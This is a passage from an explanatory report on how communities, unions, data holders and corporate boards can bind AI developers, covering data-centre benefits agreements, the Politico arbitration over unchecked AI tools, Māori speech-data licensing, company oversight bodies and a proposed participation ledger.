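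Such a body would repair the fourth step of the chain most thoroughly. The investigators who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had to accept the questions and dates the company chose, whereas a board with subpoena powers could set its own. The board would not provide compensation. To encourage companies to cooperate, US law keeps the transport board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although claimants can use much of the factual evidence.

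The main objection is that many AI harms are harder to notice than an air crash. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm wrongly flagged slightly more women than men, which would not have prompted anyone to call in investigators. Investigations are also slow. The board took 20 months to report on Herzberg's death, and an AI developer may replace its models several times in that period. A board could publish its factual findings early. It could also treat a pattern of complaints as a reason to investigate, but somebody would have to collect those complaints.

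### An international record of harms

Partial international records of AI incidents exist, and Rowe and colleagues give the sizes of two. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to find incidents in the news and lists over 17,000. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions, has over 1,600 reports. The tenfold difference suggests that the two use different definitions of an incident. Neither can compel companies to contribute.

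Medicine has a more formal record. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries, the World Health Organization set up an international programme in 1968 to pool reports of suspected side effects. National authorities send reports in a common format, and analysts look for drugs and reactions that occur together more often than expected. Authorities in a country with three cases may then learn that those cases are part of a pattern. An AI record could similarly link the cases of a man in Ohio and a woman in Kenya whom the same software had misidentified, provided each report named the system and its version.

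The main objection to incident records is under-reporting. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported, even though doctors are trained to recognise them. AI harms would probably be reported even less often, since the people affected often don't know what caused them. Incident records also count harms without counting uses, so a popular system that rarely fails can look more dangerous than one that fails often but has few users.

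A record provides no remedy itself, but an ombudsman could use it to find people with the same complaint, and an investigator could use it to decide where to start. For someone like Lipps, the ombudsman should come first, because it is the only one of the three that can lead to a remedy for an individual. To help her, it would need authority over both police departments and Clearview, and she would have to be told about the face-recognition match when officers arrested her.

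## Agreements and boards that can bind a developer

Giving an ombudsman authority over Clearview would require a statute. People can sometimes bind a company without one, but only if they control something the company needs.

| Source of leverage | What people can withhold | What they can obtain | Who enforces the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Rezoning, utility connections, public support | Money, limits on water and noise, regular reports | The city or group that signed, in court |
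| Labour | Agreement to a contract, and in the last resort work | Notice of new tools, bargaining, human review | An arbitrator |
| Data | Recordings, texts and permission to use them | Licence terms, a share of the benefits | Whoever holds the data, in court |
| A seat with legal powers | Votes for directors, approval of a release | New leadership, a halt to a product | The board itself, and sometimes a state official |

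### Land: bargaining over a data centre

In a community benefits agreement, a company that wants to build something signs a binding contract to provide certain benefits, and in return a city or community group supports the project or agrees not to oppose it. According to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*, the city or group may write to state permitting authorities in favour of the project or give up a lawsuit against it. The parties usually inform the public, negotiate, draft and sign the contract, and then must carry out and enforce it. A city has the most leverage before it grants a rezoning or a utility connection, and the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* describes cities that require a signed agreement before granting these approvals.

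In *Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists compared ten data centre contracts, some of which it could get only through public records requests. Nine dealt with taxes and eight with payments to the community, but only six dealt with water, six with energy and five with noise.

The most useful clauses contain a number that someone can measure. Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated a noise limit of 55 decibels at the edge of the site, where its zoning would have allowed 70. The builder's allowance of drinking water will fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000 once a system for reclaimed water is ready. In Festus, Missouri, the builders must pay for any expansion of the power supply, which helps to keep that cost off other customers' bills. St. Louis requires a yearly noise report from a third party. Warrenton, Missouri, requires at least 35 jobs in each of two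 phases, with average pay of at least $100,000, and charges the builder more if it falls short. (FAS concludes that none of the ten had binding terms on employment, but its own entries for Warrenton and El Paso describe penalties.)

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed the best-known of these agreements with Chirisa Technology Parks and its partners. They plan about two million square feet of data centres on two campuses, and Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* mentions a $6 billion commitment from CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. The talks took several months, and the council vote was set for 20 November 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). The contract runs for twenty years. The promises below come from City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, and most of the weaknesses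 from Columbia's analysis:

| Subject | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons a day per campus; the previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000 | No efficiency standard for the cooling system |
| Noise | No louder than the existing background at nearby homes and parks | No decibel figure, and each campus might comply while the two together exceed the limit |
| Electricity | 100% clean | The owners can buy renewable energy credits instead of clean power |
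| Jobs | A plan with percentage goals for local hiring | Only "good faith efforts", with no minimum |
| Money | $10 million to an economic development fund and $10 million to a clean energy fund, in stages | A small committee with no direct community representative decides how to spend the first fund |
| Monitoring | A public report on clean energy every April, and a website for complaints | No yearly report on water or noise |
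| Penalties | After 30 to 60 days to put a breach right, the city can ask a court for an order, including closure | The city needs money and staff to sue |

The sources disagree on some figures. Columbia expects 300 permanent jobs and FAS expects 150. The city counts an early payment of $250,000 as part of the $20 million, while the other two add it on top. Either way, the contribution is about a third of 1% of CoreWeave's commitment. If the owners miss the clean-energy target, they pay from a $10 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay the city on their behalf) and have no further liability. They would therefore save money by missing the target if clean power cost them more than $10 million.

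Still, Lancaster gave the builders no city tax breaks, while most of the other places did. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund but expects to rebate about $529 million in property tax over 20 years, or about $29 for every dollar in the fund. The city keeps the tax it doesn't rebate, and the builder might have gone elsewhere without the offer. But residents can't judge the deal if they hear only about the $18 million.

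A contract can also bind the community. Frederick County will get more than $110 million, including $5 million for community solar power and $1 million for a fire engine, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). In exchange, the county freezes its zoning rules during construction, and any later rule that reduces the project's density counts as a breach. Maryland's Supreme Court had already blocked a referendum that could have undone the zoning. In DeKalb, Illinois, later local ordinances don't apply to the project there unless the builders accept them.

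Memphis residents had no contract with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when it turned a disused factory into a data centre in 2024. Because the site was already industrial, xAI did not need the rezoning vote that gives a city much of its leverage, and several council members learned of the project from the news. For extra power, the company installed gas turbines near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry. In spring 2025 environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines on the site, none with an air permit. The county health department had treated them as temporary and exempt from permitting.

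Residents spoke at a crowded hearing in April, and in June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. The city council also earmarked a quarter of xAI's city property tax for nearby neighbourhoods. Residents got some money and a limit on the turbines, but only after breathing the exhaust for a year. A contract signed at the start could have limited the number of turbines and provided money for air monitors, though nobody could have made xAI sign it.

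Communities without a contract with a developer can sue, but lawsuits are slow. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reports that residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, are suing over a hard-to-measure hum from a Microsoft data centre. *Upper Burrell residents decry transparency as data center progresses* (Hollie, 2026) reports that a project in Upper Burrell, Pennsylvania, kept advancing despite a lawsuit and a moratorium.

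Communities' bargaining position may be improving. Of 42 local measures on data centres that FAS reviewed, 33 date from 2026. In June that year, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, chose to ban data centres. A builder is more likely to make concessions when a community might really refuse. But even a well-written agreement covers only the facility, so Lancaster can limit how much water the servers use but not what AI developers run on them.

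### Labour: the Politico contract

A union can refuse to agree to a contract and, if talks fail, call a strike. American unions usually give up the right to strike while a contract is in force, so most contracts provide for binding arbitration to enforce their terms.

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before management introduces AI tools that could affect their jobs. It also requires human oversight and compliance with the newsroom's ethical standards.

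Politico then introduced two tools without following these steps. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, produced policy reports for paying subscribers. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that no editor checked either tool's output and that both made errors. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and the arbitration hearing took place in July 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. After months of more talks, the company agreed to shut down the report-builder and not to revive the summaries.

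This account comes from the union, which presents the result as a total victory, but the outcome is still unusually good by the four-part test. The contract entitled staff to information and a voice, the arbitrator gave an independent judgement, and management withdrew the products. The clauses did not ban AI, so Politico might have kept both tools if it had given notice, bargained and assigned an editor.

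The case took 15 months to reach a ruling, long after the convention and the debate had ended. A contract could require the employer to suspend a disputed tool until the arbitrator decides. The contract in this case protected only the roughly 225 journalists the union represents, so subscribers who had received faulty reports could not file a grievance. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and the freelance workers who label training data for AI developers seldom do.

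Politico was a deployer, so the ruling did not directly bind the supplier of its report-builder. A union can still influence a supplier if enough employers have signed similar clauses, because it becomes hard to sell those employers a tool that no editor can check.

### Data: who decides how a language is used

Developers cannot easily collect recordings of a small language without its speakers. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading phrases aloud. About 2,500 people supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and the broadcaster used it to build speech-recognition tools. It refused to give the recordings to outside companies. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, permits uses that benefit Māori.

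The broadcaster could enforce this because it held the files, but it had no control over Māori speech elsewhere on the internet. When OpenAI released its speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022, the training data included more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku publicly objected. Withholding data gives a community leverage only if developers can't get an adequate substitute by scraping the web.

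Many Indigenous groups use the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to describe what they want from data users. Under these principles, a community should gain from the use of its data and decide who may use it. Users should be able to show how their work supports the community, and should consider its rights and welfare throughout. The principles are not law, so a community has to write them into a licence or persuade a funder to require them. Its legal position may be weak, because few countries clearly recognise collective ownership of data.

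A community also has to decide who will exercise its authority. It can let the trustees of a data trust decide on its behalf, or it can form a commons, keep the authority and make the rules through its own meetings or councils. *To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, favours the commons and describes two projects. In Malawi, researchers from New York University and local partners are creating a voice-based system for reporting crises, and community councils are meant to oversee its data, model updates and deployment. In the Philippines, Kalinga State University is working on a collection of Indigenous knowledge, and communities will control its digital use.

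If a company asks to use a community's recordings to create synthetic voices, trustees could take legal advice and answer within a week, but they might misjudge how elders would feel about hearing a dead relative's voice. That concern is more likely to come up at a community meeting. However, a meeting takes longer, and the people who attend may not represent everyone whose voice is in the collection. The Malawi project's spending on travel, translation and payments to participants already exceeds typical AI development budgets.

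The essay calls these projects early experiments and reports no case in which a council has refused a model update. Until one does, the commons is a promising design with little evidence to support it. A mixed form might suit many communities. Members would vote on the rules and on any new kind of use, and trustees would handle routine requests and emergencies. Members could dismiss the trustees.

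### Boards: advice, votes and vetoes

Companies can also put outsiders on a board. The board's power depends on who appoints its members and what they can stop the company from doing, and is hard to judge from its name.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can block | Seats for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 ethics council | Google | Nothing | None reserved |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | Nothing | None reserved |
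| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta and the co-chairs it had picked; now mainly the board itself | Meta's decisions on individual posts | None reserved, though users can appeal and anyone can comment |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | No product decision, but it can replace four of seven directors | None reserved |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit organisation | The release of a model | None reserved |

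Google announced an eight-member council in March 2019 to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, so employees with no formal role in the council had more effect on Google's plans than the council's members did.

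In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took its ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. Three years later the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, which was the only sanction they had, and Axon paused the project.

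Meta has to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, and a separate trust holds the board's funding. Meta has to respond to the board's wider policy recommendations, which affect far more people, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its public mission. The Trust has no power over products, but it holds a special share that lets it appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the founders together control 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Buyers of ordinary shares therefore have little power to make the company put profit first or behave more safely.

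The Trust has limited power over Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's share filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can replace directors who approved a dangerous model, but they can't stop its release. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board. By October one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

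The company also has a check on the Trust. A board committee can refuse the trustees' choice for one of the Trust's four seats and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on the board's nominating committee.

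In October the trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, adds that a fifth trustee had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, but a trustee who hopes for such a job could avoid conflict with management. Barring trustees from jobs at the company for several years after they leave the trust would reduce this risk.

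OpenAI's committee has the most direct veto. An October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee is also due to receive Transluce's full report, a rare case of an outside examiner's findings reaching people who can stop a product. Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but many of the Foundation's other directors also serve on the commercial company's board. Outsiders have little way to tell how willing the committee is to use its power.

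OpenAI's history is a reason for caution. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it clearly had the legal power to do. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days, while most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. An independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. A future committee that halts a profitable model will probably face similar pressure. It is more likely to withstand that pressure if it has published its criteria beforehand and the attorney general is prepared to back it.

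None of these bodies guarantees affected people a seat. A company could reserve two places for people nominated by unions and civil rights groups and give them the same access to documents as other members. They would still be a minority, but they could put a complaint like Lipps's on the agenda and make the others vote on it.

### Recording what people asked for

A binding agreement is easier to enforce if both sides can see what people asked for and what the company did about it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a computer-readable record that links each contribution from the public to changes in a system.

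Suppose residents testing an image generator for urban planning notice that its parks lack continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would handle the complaint as follows:

1. It records the complaint, with the terms on consent, privacy, payment and reuse.
2. The maintainers record what they changed in response, such as the training data or a rule.
3. They turn the complaint into a test, for example a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide, and run it before and after the change.
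4. They run it again on every new version.
5. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" asking the organisation to pause that function until it passes.
6. If the test catches a fault, the people who contributed it can earn credits, which a contract may convert into payment.

A ledger for Amsterdam's welfare project would have shown that the Participation Council's objection to using applicants' age led to the removal of that variable, while its objection that the whole system was disproportionate led to no change. Anyone reading the ledger could have asked the city why.

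Mushkani looked for five kinds of evidence that a ledger would need in the public documents of four urban AI projects known for involving residents. The documents fully covered four of the 20 possible entries. Only one project stated its terms of payment, and none fully documented which contributions had led to which changes. This supports the case for better records, although the projects may have kept information they didn't publish.

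No public body has yet used the ledger in a working system. The ledger records what maintainers say they changed, so somebody still has to check that they did. A voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to obey it or is required to by contract. Mushkani suggests that public agencies make such records a condition of purchase, which would give the ledger legal force.

A detailed record of who complained could also expose people to retaliation, and credits could attract worthless contributions. Pseudonyms, limits on credits and independent checks would help. The ledger needs a separate entry for refusals and the organisation's answer to them, because an objection to a system's existence is harder to turn into a test than a complaint about its tone or accuracy.

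### Organised places and bought silence

IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, supports community benefits agreements but warns that they depend on bargaining power, which is unevenly distributed. The economics of choosing a site make this worse. A builder will not pay a town more than the extra cost of going to its next-best site (M), and the town should not accept less than the cost of the harm it will suffer (H). A fair bargain is therefore possible only if

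H < M

In a hypothetical example, moving would cost the builder of a data centre $40 million, and the harm to the town comes to $15 million. The town can ask for any compensation between those two amounts. If a neighbouring county offers the builder a $30 million tax break, the cost of moving falls to $10 million. The town then has to accept a loss or let the data centre go to the county.

Better negotiators can't solve that problem alone. A state could set minimum standards for water, noise and power costs statewide, and let communities bargain for more. Standard clauses would help communities without specialist lawyers. The NAACP's model agreement would require 40–50% local hiring, independent yearly audits, the return of subsidies and rising penalties for violations.

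People who have nothing to withhold from a developer need rules that don't depend on bargaining. Angela Lipps could not refuse Clearview a permit or go on strike against it, and the company did not need her consent.

The charge that companies buy silence is partly true, because these agreements are usually designed so that the builder pays to end opposition. A community may reasonably drop a lawsuit in return for enforceable limits, but secrecy about the agreement is harder to defend. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* reports that officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements. In DeKalb, the city must let the builders review and redact documents before it answers a public records request.

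Offering residents money doesn't always win their consent. *Pennsylvania Residents Still Standing Their Ground*, by Myle, reports that some residents turned down an offer of $10,000 per household for a data centre called Project Hazelnut. But a poorer household may not feel free to refuse, and payments to individuals can divide neighbours who would have got more by bargaining together.

Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund raises a related difficulty on a much larger scale. The company plans to give the fund 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the valuation expected before its stock-market listing. Kahn reports that the money will go to charities and possibly to people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs. The fund could do a great deal of good, but the company sets the terms of the gift, and charities that hope for a grant may hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

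A city can reduce the danger by refusing any clause that stops residents from complaining, talking to journalists or reporting to a regulator. It can also publish the full draft agreement at least a month before the vote. The community group Lancaster Stands Up says it received a version of Lancaster's agreement two days before the council voted.
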